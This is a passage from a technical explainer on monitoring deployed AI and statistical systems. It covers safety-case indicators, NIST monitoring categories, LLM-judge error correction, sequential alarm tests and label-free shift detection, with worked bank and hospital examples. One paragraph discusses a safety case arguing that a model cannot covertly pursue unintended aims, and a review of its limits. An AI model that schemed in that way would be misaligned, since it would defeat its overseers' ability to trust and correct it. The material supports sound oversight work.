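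The last column is easy to leave out. At the workshops behind the NIST report, Rao and colleagues heard that it was unclear what should happen after someone detected an anomaly. The person named should have the authority to change or stop the system, because otherwise an alarm may be passed on without anyone acting on it.

### Indicators in safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of advanced AI have borrowed the safety case from other industries, mainly to argue that a finished model lacks dangerous capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this work for paying too little attention to the rest of the system's life, which safety cases in those industries are meant to cover.

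In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. The argument rests partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that such awareness also makes a product more useful, so the developer will try to increase it. The reviewers want a safety case to state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An indicator could specify that behaviour.

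In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that after each update, the developer should have to support the claim that the system remains acceptably safe. The support includes a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version, and safety performance indicators that stay within bounds declared in advance.

Their case study of a government pilot, in which a language model replaced one of two people who score tenders, doesn't test that proposal. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human-AI pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the human pairs 3.0%, a difference of less than one tender. The acceptance threshold was 5%, so the human-AI pairs could have been noticeably less consistent than the human pairs and still passed.

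Some developers already publish numerical limits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, describes one framework under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. These limits apply to test questions, so a model could stay within them while its behaviour with real users got worse.

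The operator should set the limit before seeing the data, because an operator that sets it afterwards can always choose one that the system meets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions may become more ad hoc if the limit is not set in advance.

### Six kinds of monitoring

A list of claims will probably have gaps, and the six categories in NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) help to find them. The last column gives examples for the bank.

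| Category | What the operator wants to know | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Defaults per 100 approved loans |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes a month when scoring is unavailable |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Share of refused applicants who understand the reason |
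| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | Successful attempts to get another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Refusal letters that lack a required explanation |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Share of households in each district that can get a loan |

Rao and colleagues drafted a set of categories from an initial 23 papers and compared it with drafts by three language models. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. The literature review grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team revised the categories in response to participants' comments.

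The report organises the difficulties that practitioners and researchers describe, but it does not test monitoring methods. Its main finding is that validated methods are scarce. Practitioners agreed that monitoring is necessary but lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and agreed thresholds for starting a review. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

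### Rates and totals

Because risk is an average per case, it can fall while total harm rises. Suppose the bank's chatbot has 1 million conversations a week and gives harmful advice in 4 of every 100,000, or 40 a week. An update cuts the rate to 2 per 100,000, but use grows to 3 million conversations a week, so the number with harmful advice rises to 60. To keep the total at 40, the bank would have had to cut the rate to about 1.3 per 100,000.

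The rate shows whether the chatbot has become safer to use. The total shows how many people need help and whether the complaints team can cope. In this example, the rate stays below the bank's alarm level of 4 per 100,000, while the total passes the limit of 50 a week.

A higher total doesn't necessarily mean more people are being harmed overall. If the extra 2 million conversations used to go to staff who gave harmful advice 5 times per 100,000, the staff and chatbot together caused 140 cases a week before the change. The bank needs to know what the chatbot replaced before it can judge the increase.

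The denominator also needs a fixed definition. If an update splits each conversation into three shorter ones, the rate of bad advice per conversation falls by two-thirds, even though customers receive the same amount.

For very rare events, the operator has to pool data across the whole system. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the safety case allows. If the fleet drives 100 million kilometres and the true rate equals the allowed rate, three or more incidents will still occur about 8% of the time, and four or more about 2%.

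### Outcomes that arrive late

True outcomes are often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. Delay is the easiest of these to handle, but it can produce very misleading figures.

Suppose 1% of a bank's loans default in each month of their first year, so 12% default by the end of it. The bank has issued 1,000 loans at the start of each of the past six months. The oldest loans have had six months to default and the newest only one, so the bank has recorded 210 defaults on 6,000 loans, or 3.5%. If loans defaulted at three times the expected rate, the figure would be 10.5%, still below an alarm level of 12%.

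The bank should compare loans of the same age. In this example, the bank expects 3% of the loans made in any month to default within three months. If 9% do, the bank can act nine months before it has the full-year figure.

An early sign, such as a missed first payment, gives even faster warning. But the bank's own actions can make the sign a poor predictor of the outcome. If the bank starts sending payment reminders, fewer borrowers may miss the first payment while just as many default later, so the bank has to keep checking the early sign against final outcomes. Herd and Heinemann suggest that an operator waiting for new outcomes could give the old ones less weight, so that stale evidence doesn't dominate.

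### Outcomes that are costly to check

An insurer can usually find out whether a claim is fraudulent, but investigations are expensive, so insurers tend to investigate the claims that look most suspicious. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), this can mislead them about what fraud looks like, because they never check the kinds of claim their model rates as low-risk.

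The paper recommends making the selection partly random. If the model gives one claim a 40% probability of fraud and another 10%, the insurer should be four times as likely to pick the first, instead of always picking it. In simulations, the model learned the true pattern over time with this strategy, though there is still no mathematical proof.

Random audits can also give an unbiased estimate of the overall fraud rate if the insurer knows each claim's chance of selection. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims, investigates all 100 that the model flags, and finds 30 frauds. It also investigates 90 of the other 900 at random and finds 2. Each of those 90 represents ten claims, so the insurer counts the 2 frauds as 20. Adding the 30 flagged frauds gives an estimate of 50, or 5% of all claims. If it had investigated only the flagged claims, it would have missed two-fifths of the estimated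 total.

The estimate is rough, since two frauds in 90 claims are compatible with anything from 2 to about 70 among the 900. The insurer can narrow that range by auditing more unflagged claims, and it should keep doing some of these audits even if they rarely find fraud.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

An audit cannot reveal whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made. Retraining on selective labels, which record outcomes only for approved applicants, can reinforce the model's errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender approves only the 10% who have a certain feature. All of them repay, so retraining strengthens the model's association between the feature and repayment. The model predicts with increasing confidence that the other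 90% would default, and no record ever contradicts it. This happens even though the model has no effect on anyone's ability to repay.

The bank from the earlier sections refuses all 200 applicants with irregular incomes. It knows its model was wrong about 80 steady earners. Its total errors among the 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 80, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, to 280, if all of them would have. The table compares ways to narrow that range.

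| Approach | True error rate across all applicants | Cost | What the estimate relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the bank's own records | 8% to 28% | None | Nothing |
| Approve 20 of the 200 at random | About 12% to 20% | About $52,000 | The loans have the bank's normal terms |
| Audit refused applicants' later loans elsewhere | Depends on who got a loan | Credit records and staff time | Other lenders' customers and terms are similar |
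| Assume that 40% to 80% would default | 12% to 20% | None | The assumption is true |

Random approvals give the most direct evidence. On average, 12 of the 20 borrowers default and 8 repay, so the model's estimated error rate is 16%, which matches the true rate. The range in the table is a rough 95% confidence interval. The 12 defaults cost $60,000, and the bank saves $8,000 by not turning away 8 good customers.

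Exploration is sometimes much cheaper. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the average score by only about 0.5%, or roughly $1.50 per decision. That score does not capture the full effect on cash collected, and a poor choice of how to pursue a debt presumably costs less than a bad loan. In criminal justice, random decisions may be indefensible, since a court could hardly release defendants at random to learn who would reoffend.

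A random audit works when the outcome exists regardless of the decision. For example, a hospital can test a random sample of patients whom its model rated as low risk, because the rating doesn't affect whether they have the disease. A lender that refuses a loan has no repayment to observe, so it can only look for loans that refused applicants got elsewhere. Those applicants are probably better risks than the rest because another lender approved them, and they may have borrowed on different terms.

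Assumptions cost the bank nothing, but it cannot check them against its own records. In the table, assuming a default rate between 40% and 80% gives the same range for the error rate as 20 random approvals. If the true default rate were 20%, the error rate would be 24%, well outside that range.

Valdrighi and colleagues use such limits in training. Their method uses the real outcomes of accepted applicants and, for refused applicants, assumes something close to the worst case the limits allow. They prove a bound on how far the model can be, after one round of retraining, from the one that complete outcomes would have produced, and narrower limits reduce that distance. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training on every applicant's outcome.

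Lenders also commonly guess the missing outcomes and train on the guesses, a practice called reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) found that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit scoring and that correcting the evaluation is more promising. When a lender used the corrected evaluation to choose its acceptance rate, profit rose by about 8%.

A lender that can afford random approvals should make a few continuously, because they are the only remedy in the table that would reveal a wrong assumption about how refused applicants would repay its loans.

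### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Operators of chatbots often have more conversations than people can read, so they use a second language model as a judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it correctly leaves unflagged, and its false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The judge's flags are a mixture of correct and false ones:

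flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula requires a judge that flags harmful conversations more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. Suppose 0.1% of a health chatbot's conversations are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. For every 100,000 conversations, the numbers are:

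| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.08% of conversations, almost eleven times the true rate. The correction subtracts the false-positive rate of 1% and divides the remaining 0.079% by 0.79, which gives 0.1%.

But the operator has to estimate the judge's specificity. If it uses 99.1% instead of 99%, the formula gives 0.23%, more than double the true rate. If it uses 98.9%, the estimate falls below zero. Small errors matter this much because the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers. To estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations.

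Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Write p for the flagged rate among n conversations, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If people have checked m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless conversations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1−q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

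When harm is rare, θ is close to zero and the last term in the brackets almost disappears. If the judge has read many conversations, the middle term is then the largest, so most human checks should be of harmless cases. Even with 1,000 such checks, the standard error in the health chatbot example is about 0.4 percentage points, four times the rate the operator wants to measure.

The correction is much more practical for common outcomes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity marks 30% of answers as correct. About 200 human-checked answers are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

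Error rates measured on one set of cases may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stayed the same. The specificity was estimated from only 94 pairs, three of which GPT-5.4 got wrong, so the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

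*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ a lot between the models it evaluates. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance. In one comparison, using the same correction for the judge's errors on both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. An operator that updates its chatbot should therefore measure the judge's errors again.

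For rare harms, it is usually better to have people read the flagged conversations. In the health chatbot example, they would read 1,079 conversations and find the 80 harmful ones, assuming they make no mistakes. To look for harmful conversations the judge missed, the operator can read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### When a review finds no harm

The sample may well contain no harmful conversations. If each conversation has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

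(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Reading 300 conversations without finding harm supports a claim that at most 1% are harmful. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, people would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding harm.

If reviewers read 3,000 of the health chatbot's 98,921 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, then at most about 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or 99, are harmful. Adding the 80 that people confirmed among the flagged conversations gives a total between 80 and 179 per 100,000, and the true number in this example is 100. The reviewers read about 4,000 conversations in all, far fewer than the 38,000 needed to measure the judge's specificity to within 0.1 points. If they had found one harmful conversation in the unflagged sample, the upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged conversations would have been about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, where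 n is the sample size.

The bound holds only for a random sample of independent cases. The operator would learn much less about everyone else from 3,000 conversations with 30 heavy users. Reviewers also miss some harmful conversations. If they recognise only 80%, the bound rises to about 3.75/n.

The number of cases people can review limits which alarm levels are realistic. To show that its chatbot stays below 4 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, the bank would need 75,000 randomly chosen conversations with no harmful answers. A team that reads 500 a month would need more than 12 years. The bank would do better to have people check the conversations that a judge flags or a customer complains about, and to add a more frequent leading indicator, such as answers that give the wrong payment deadline.

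## Testing for rising risk while controlling false alarms

An operator that has collected outcomes for some of its cases can test whether the system's risk has risen, but running an ordinary statistical test every week produces too many false alarms. A test's false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when risk has not risen beyond the tolerance. If this rate is 5% and the weekly tests are independent, a system that never gets worse has a 0.95⁵², or 7%, chance of passing all 52 tests in a year. The operator therefore has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

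Operators that add each week's cases to the old ones and retest them all have a milder version of the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated it with yes-or-no data, recomputing an ordinary lower confidence bound after every new observation. They set the bound to be wrong 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10% and kept growing.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate among the planned tests. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans, accepts an error rate of up to 15%, and has a specialist check the model's readings of 100 random scans a week. A single test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm when more than about 21% of the week's checked readings were wrong. Dividing that 5% among a year's 52 weekly tests gives each test about 0.1%, which raises the alarm level to about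 26%. If the model's true error rate rose to 20%, the corrected test would have only about a 5% chance of detecting the rise in any given week, because it doesn't use the evidence from earlier weeks.

### A bound that holds at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid the problem by using a lower bound on risk that holds at all times at once. An ordinary 97.5% lower bound has a 2.5% chance of being too high each time somebody computes it. Theirs has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, however often the operator looks. The procedure has four steps:

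1. Before release, measure the average loss on held-out cases and compute an upper confidence bound on the risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in risk that the operator will accept.
3. As outcomes arrive, keep updating the lower bound on the risk in use.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound from step 1 plus the tolerance.

If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but makes no assumption about the kind of shift. Outcomes can arrive late or in batches.

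Suppose the hospital's model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 held-out scans and the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives an upper bound 4.3 points above the measured rate. In their simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas got a margin of about 2.5 points by using newer formulas that account for how much the losses vary. With that margin, the alarm sounds when the lower bound passes 17.5%.

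Their main simulation also used 1,000 held-out points and a tolerance of five points. The cases came from two overlapping classes, and the model was the best possible one for data in which class 1 made up a quarter of cases. They changed that share to each of 20 values between 10% and 90%, fed the test 40 batches of 50 cases, and repeated this 250 times. Larger increases in error set off the alarm more often and after fewer cases, and the newer formulas detected more increases than Hoeffding's inequality did.

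The same set-up shows that guarding against false alarms can mean missing harmful increases in risk. The model's calculated error rate is 12.7% on the original data and passes the tolerance once class 1 exceeds about 44% of cases. But the alarm threshold is about 20%, which the true error rate reaches only when class 1 is about 53% of cases. When class 1 is between about 44% and 53% of cases, the increase is harmful by the operator's own definition, yet the test will usually not raise an alarm, however long it runs. The only way to narrow that gap is to test more cases before release.

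In the earlier image tests, only some of the visible distortions were harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran each digit test 50 times, again in batches of 50, and clean digits caused no rise in error. In the fog test, they tolerated a five-point rise in how often the system's set of candidate labels left out the right one. The same fog did less harm when they made the sets larger. An operator may therefore need to reassess a shift after changing a setting, even if the model is the same.

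### Testing by betting

A second way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that risk is acceptable. The hospital starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each checked scan, it multiplies the stake by 5/3 if the model was wrong or by 15/17 if the model was right. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the true error rate is exactly 15%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

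0.15 × 5/3 + 0.85 × 15/17 = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

If the error rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Otherwise, stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how many scans the hospital checks or how often it looks at the stake.

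After 100 checked scans, the stake depends only on the number of errors:

| Errors in 100 scans | Stake |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 15.6 |
| 25 | 29.5 |

If the error rate has risen to 25%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 0.25 × ln(5/3) + 0.75 × ln(15/17), or about 0.034, per checked scan. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3, which takes roughly 90 checked scans. If the specialist checks 5% of all scans, the model will have read about 1,800 by then. The interval between a harmful change and the alarm is called the detection delay.

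The multipliers 5/3 and 15/17 are best for an error rate of 25%, since they equal 0.25/0.15 and 0.75/0.85, but they do badly when the increase is smaller. The table compares them with multipliers of 4/3 and 16/17, which suit an error rate of 20%.

| True error rate | Delay with the bet for 25% | Delay with the bet for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | May never raise an alarm | About 1,450 checked scans |
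| 20% | About 1,500 | About 330 |
| 25% | About 90 | About 115 |
| 30% | About 45 | About 70 |

The more cautious bet does slightly worse when the increase in risk is large, but much better when it is small. The hospital can also split its stake between several bets and raise an alarm when their total reaches 20, which still keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

The guarantee covers only one test, so an operator running a 5% test on each of four indicators has up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising each alarm level from 20 to 80 brings that limit back to 5%, but increases the delay in the 25% example from about 90 checked scans to about 130.

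### Charts that forget a good record

A long run of good results makes this kind of test slow to detect a later rise in risk. Suppose the error rate stays at 15% for the first 1,000 checked scans and then jumps to 25%. By then the stake will typically have shrunk to about a ten-trillionth of its starting value. It has to make up that loss first, so the test takes about 970 checked scans to detect the jump instead of 90.

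A cumulative-sum chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control, solves this by resetting the stake to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. On a logarithmic scale, the hospital adds 0.51 to a running sum for each error, subtracts 0.125 for each correct reading, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would go negative. Detecting a jump to a 25% error rate then takes at most about 90 checked scans on average, even after years of good results.

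But a chart that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the chance of ever raising one cannot be limited. Statisticians instead control the average time to a false alarm. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, shows that with an alarm level of A, this average is at least A cases and the chance of a false alarm in the first m cases is at most m/A.

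| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Delay if error rises to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 20 checked scans | About 90 checked scans |
| 1,000 | At least 1,000 | About 200 |
| 10,000 | At least 10,000 | About 270 |

Each tenfold increase in the alarm level adds only about 70 checked scans to the delay. The guaranteed averages are also far below the true ones. By a rough calculation, the true average for a level of 1,000 is around 40,000 checked scans, or almost eight years at 100 a week. The hospital could get a more accurate figure by simulating the chart at an error rate of 15%, although this would assume the scans are independent.

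Another way to limit the influence of old results is to start a new test in every period and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false alarm rate of 5%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 periods. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies a rule with this guarantee to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. The rule compares estimates from tests that began in different months and raises an alarm when no single value fits all of them.

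When interest rates fall, many people refinance, so a model can predict too few early repayments while still ranking borrowers well. Xu therefore tested the number of early repayments separately from how strongly the model's scores were related to who repaid. The second test uses only which loans were repaid in a month, given how many were repaid. For a model frozen in 2015, the test of the number raised an alarm in January 2018, and the restarting rule detected a weaker relation in April. A separate test with a fixed start never raised an alarm, but it tested for a fall below a set limit, and the relation had stayed above that limit. In simulations of the same 116 months with no change in the relation, the restarting rule raised an alarm in about 2% to 4% of runs, far fewer than its guarantee of 20 months might suggest.

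### Averages that hide a recent rise

When risk changes over time, the lower bound of Podkopaev and Ramdas applies to the running risk, which is the average over all cases since release. After a long good record, this average can stay low even when risk has recently risen. Suppose the hospital has checked 10,000 scans with a 10% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 30%. After another 1,000 checked scans, the running error rate is only 11.8%. It passes 15% about 3,300 scans after the jump, or 33 weeks of checking.

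If the hospital averaged only the latest 500 checked scans, the average would pass 15% after about 125 more. But a few unlucky weeks can push this shorter average over the limit. A long average can also suit an operator who wants to ignore brief lapses and react only to a lasting decline. If the system could injure someone this week, the operator should also track the current risk.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use betting to test whether the current risk has exceeded a fixed limit at any time. After each case they multiply the stake by

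1 + λ(loss − ε)

where ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. The hospital's multipliers are the special case with ε = 0.15 and λ of about 0.78. Instead of fixing λ, Timans and colleagues set it from earlier losses. They bet more when the average loss is further above the limit and nothing when it is below, so the stake shrinks less during good periods. They can also calculate the size of the bet from a window of recent cases.

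The guarantee holds even when the cases depend on one another, as they can when a system's earlier outputs affect the cases it receives later. A false alarm remains unlikely as long as the expected loss on the next case, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the limit.

Timans and colleagues tried the method with a risk limit of 10% and a false alarm rate of 10%. In one experiment, they mixed a growing share of street-number pictures into a stream of ordinary photographs, and the system had to recognise those pictures as foreign. In another, they trained a classifier on 11 years of satellite images of land use and tested it on the next five. A third experiment used about 12,000 recordings from naval gas turbines as their compressors wore out. The plain running average followed the true risk well but caused too many false alarms. Among the methods with a guarantee, the betting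 method generally had the shortest delays.

Their method assumes that the operator learns the true outcome soon after each decision, and it cannot predict whether a system that is safe today will be safe next month. They also prove that the delay can be longer when the system has performed well for longer before the shift. The window reduces this delay but causes more false alarms.

### Testing with few labels

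Checking every case is usually too expensive, but a second model can label the rest cheaply. The previous section showed how unreliable such a judge can be when an operator relies on old estimates of its error rates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measure the judge's error on new cases throughout deployment. In its simplest form, their estimate of risk is

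average loss by the judge's labels on unchecked cases + (average loss by true labels − average loss by the judge's labels) on checked cases

Suppose the judge's labels put the error rate at 22% on 1,500 unchecked scans. On 100 checked scans, they put it at 20%, but the specialist finds 16%. The judge overstates the error rate on the checked scans by four points, so the corrected estimate for the unchecked scans is 18%. If both sets of scans come from the same distribution, this estimate is right on average even with a poor judge, though a better judge makes it more precise.

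In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one checked case and 15 unchecked ones at each time step. They gradually added noise to photographs until the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which uses only the checked cases. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm.

They also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions. The risk passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using only the checked cases. An improved version of the method needed about 450 steps with GPT-4.1 as the judge and about 509 with a much smaller judge.

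The judge therefore shortened the delay by roughly 10% to 20% in the two main comparisons, which makes it useful but not a replacement for true labels. Most of these experiments allowed a false alarm rate of 25%. An operator that wanted 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

### Testing without labels

An operator can monitor the inputs without extra work, but a shift in them may be harmless. Cao gives an example from US census data. A model trained in California to predict income was wrong 17.1% of the time there. The average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

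Label-free tests for harmful shifts estimate the error itself. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They then track the share of cases with a high predicted error, using the same kind of bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas. The second model's error estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as they mostly rank cases correctly by error size.

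Amoukou and colleagues' false alarm guarantee assumes that the share of cases the error estimator wrongly marks as high-error does not rise above its level before release. They found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests, but an operator without labels cannot directly check it in their own system.

The method was tested on census data by training a model in each state and using it in the others over five years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The method is worth having as an extra warning because it needs no new labels, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system is safe.

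*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that keep adjusting themselves in use. It reports that its alarms came not much later than those of a monitor with labels, but checking its main assumption still requires labelled data. When a late alarm is much worse than a false one, the paper suggests controlling the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

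Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed a monitor for models that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of old labelled cases. These two aims conflict if the new batch resembles the old cases, but if the batch differs, the model can do both, and the monitor treats that as a warning. Its detection score averaged 0.90 and 0.93 for the two models they tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

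### When the outcomes change but the inputs do not

None of these methods can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that any statistic a label-free monitor calculates is a function of the inputs. If their distribution has not changed, neither has the distribution of the statistic, so an alarm is no more likely than before. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank company shares, no summary of their predicted errors can detect a change in the relation alone better than chance.

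At the bank from the first section, the model's error rate rose from 16% to 28% when more steady earners began to default, although the applications looked the same. A second model that had learned the original error rates perfectly would still estimate the overall rate at 16%.

With the true outcomes of about 220 loans and a well-chosen bet, the bank could show that the error rate had passed 21%, five points above the original. Those outcomes may take a year to arrive, but the bank could not show this with any amount of unlabelled data.

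Experiments were consistent with the theory. Nguyen and colleagues tested their monitor on changes in the relation alone, which lowered the model's accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the detection score stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. For medical AI, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) likewise concludes that tests for this kind of change need true labels collected after deployment, despite the cost and delay.

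Feedback often produces this kind of change, as when a bank's prices alter borrowers' chances of repaying. But it can also change the inputs, as when applicants adjust their answers. A label-free monitor may detect a change in the inputs, so it can still help an operator decide when to buy more labels.

Cao tested a monitor that checks few cases until the inputs look different, then checks nearly all of them. It raises an alarm based only on the resulting labels. In a task about commuting times, where the monitor could check 0.2% of cases under normal conditions, it detected harmful input shifts after about 860 to 1,050 cases. The best of three designs that ignored the inputs took 18 to 19 times as long.

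Part of that difference is the wait for the next label. Cao proves a lower limit on the worst-case delay for any monitor that decides when to check cases using only its earlier labels. The delay is at least about the time needed to gather the evidence plus an extra wait of one divided by the normal labelling rate. At a rate of 0.2%, the extra wait is about 500 cases. It is not yet known whether any such monitor can achieve this minimum delay.

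Cao then raised the error rate without changing the inputs. With the same budget, the monitor that relied on the inputs raised no alarm in any of 500 runs, each with 200,000 cases after the change. A monitor that relied only on earlier labels missed the change in 2 runs. A combination of the two monitors missed it in 49 runs because it split its budget between them.

The combination is probably the best choice for an operator that expects both kinds of change, but the number of labels it needs can rise suddenly. When Cao moved the income model from California to Washington, where it made fewer errors, the input-triggered monitor flagged more than 99.7% of cases for labelling. An operator with a fixed number of reviewers needs to cap the number of flagged cases they label, and should reserve some of their time for randomly chosen cases whose inputs look normal.

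Even a test with complete labels detects only a rise in the loss it tracks. In the earlier example of self-fulfilling predictions, defaults rose among irregular earners while the model's squared error fell, so a test of squared error would have raised no alarm. The bank can run the same betting test on the default rate, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. An alarm would show that more borrowers were defaulting, but it would not show whether the bank's prices were the cause.

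## Separating the system's own effects from outside change

A model can seem to be failing because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients as at high risk of a complication, and 40% of them would have it without preventive treatment. Doctors treat 800 of them, chosen at random, and the treatment halves the risk. The complication then affects 160 of the treated patients and 80 of the 200 untreated ones, or 24% overall. The rate among flagged patients was 40% when the hospital tested the model, so the flag now looks less accurate, although neither the model nor the patients have changed.

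An outside change could produce the same figure. If a new surgical technique cut every patient's risk from 40% to 24% and doctors ignored the flags, the hospital would also record 240 complications.

To recover the 40%, the hospital can use the 200 patients whom nobody treated. Each flagged patient had a one-in-five chance of going untreated, so each untreated patient represents five, and the 80 complications among them count as 400. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting:

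estimated untreated risk = (1/n) × the sum of [outcome / probability of going untreated] over the untreated patients

Here n is the number of flagged patients, and the outcome is 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise. With 200 untreated patients, the estimate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The method can fail if doctors treat the sicker patients first. Suppose half of the flagged patients have an untreated risk of 60% and the other half have an untreated risk of 20%. Doctors still treat 800 in total.

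| How doctors choose | Untreated patients, sicker / less sick | Complication rate among the untreated | Estimate after weighting by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 / 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 95% of the sicker, 65% of the less sick | 25 / 175 | 25% | 40% |
| All of the sicker, 60% of the less sick | 0 / 200 | 20% | Impossible |

In the middle row, each untreated sicker patient counts as 20 people and each other untreated patient as about three. This weighting recovers the 40%, but half of the estimate depends on 25 patients, and the margin of error grows to ten percentage points. If the records don't include severity, the hospital can't weight patients this way, and its estimate stays at 25%. In the last row, every sicker patient was treated, so the data cannot show what would have happened to them without treatment.

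### Three questions about performance

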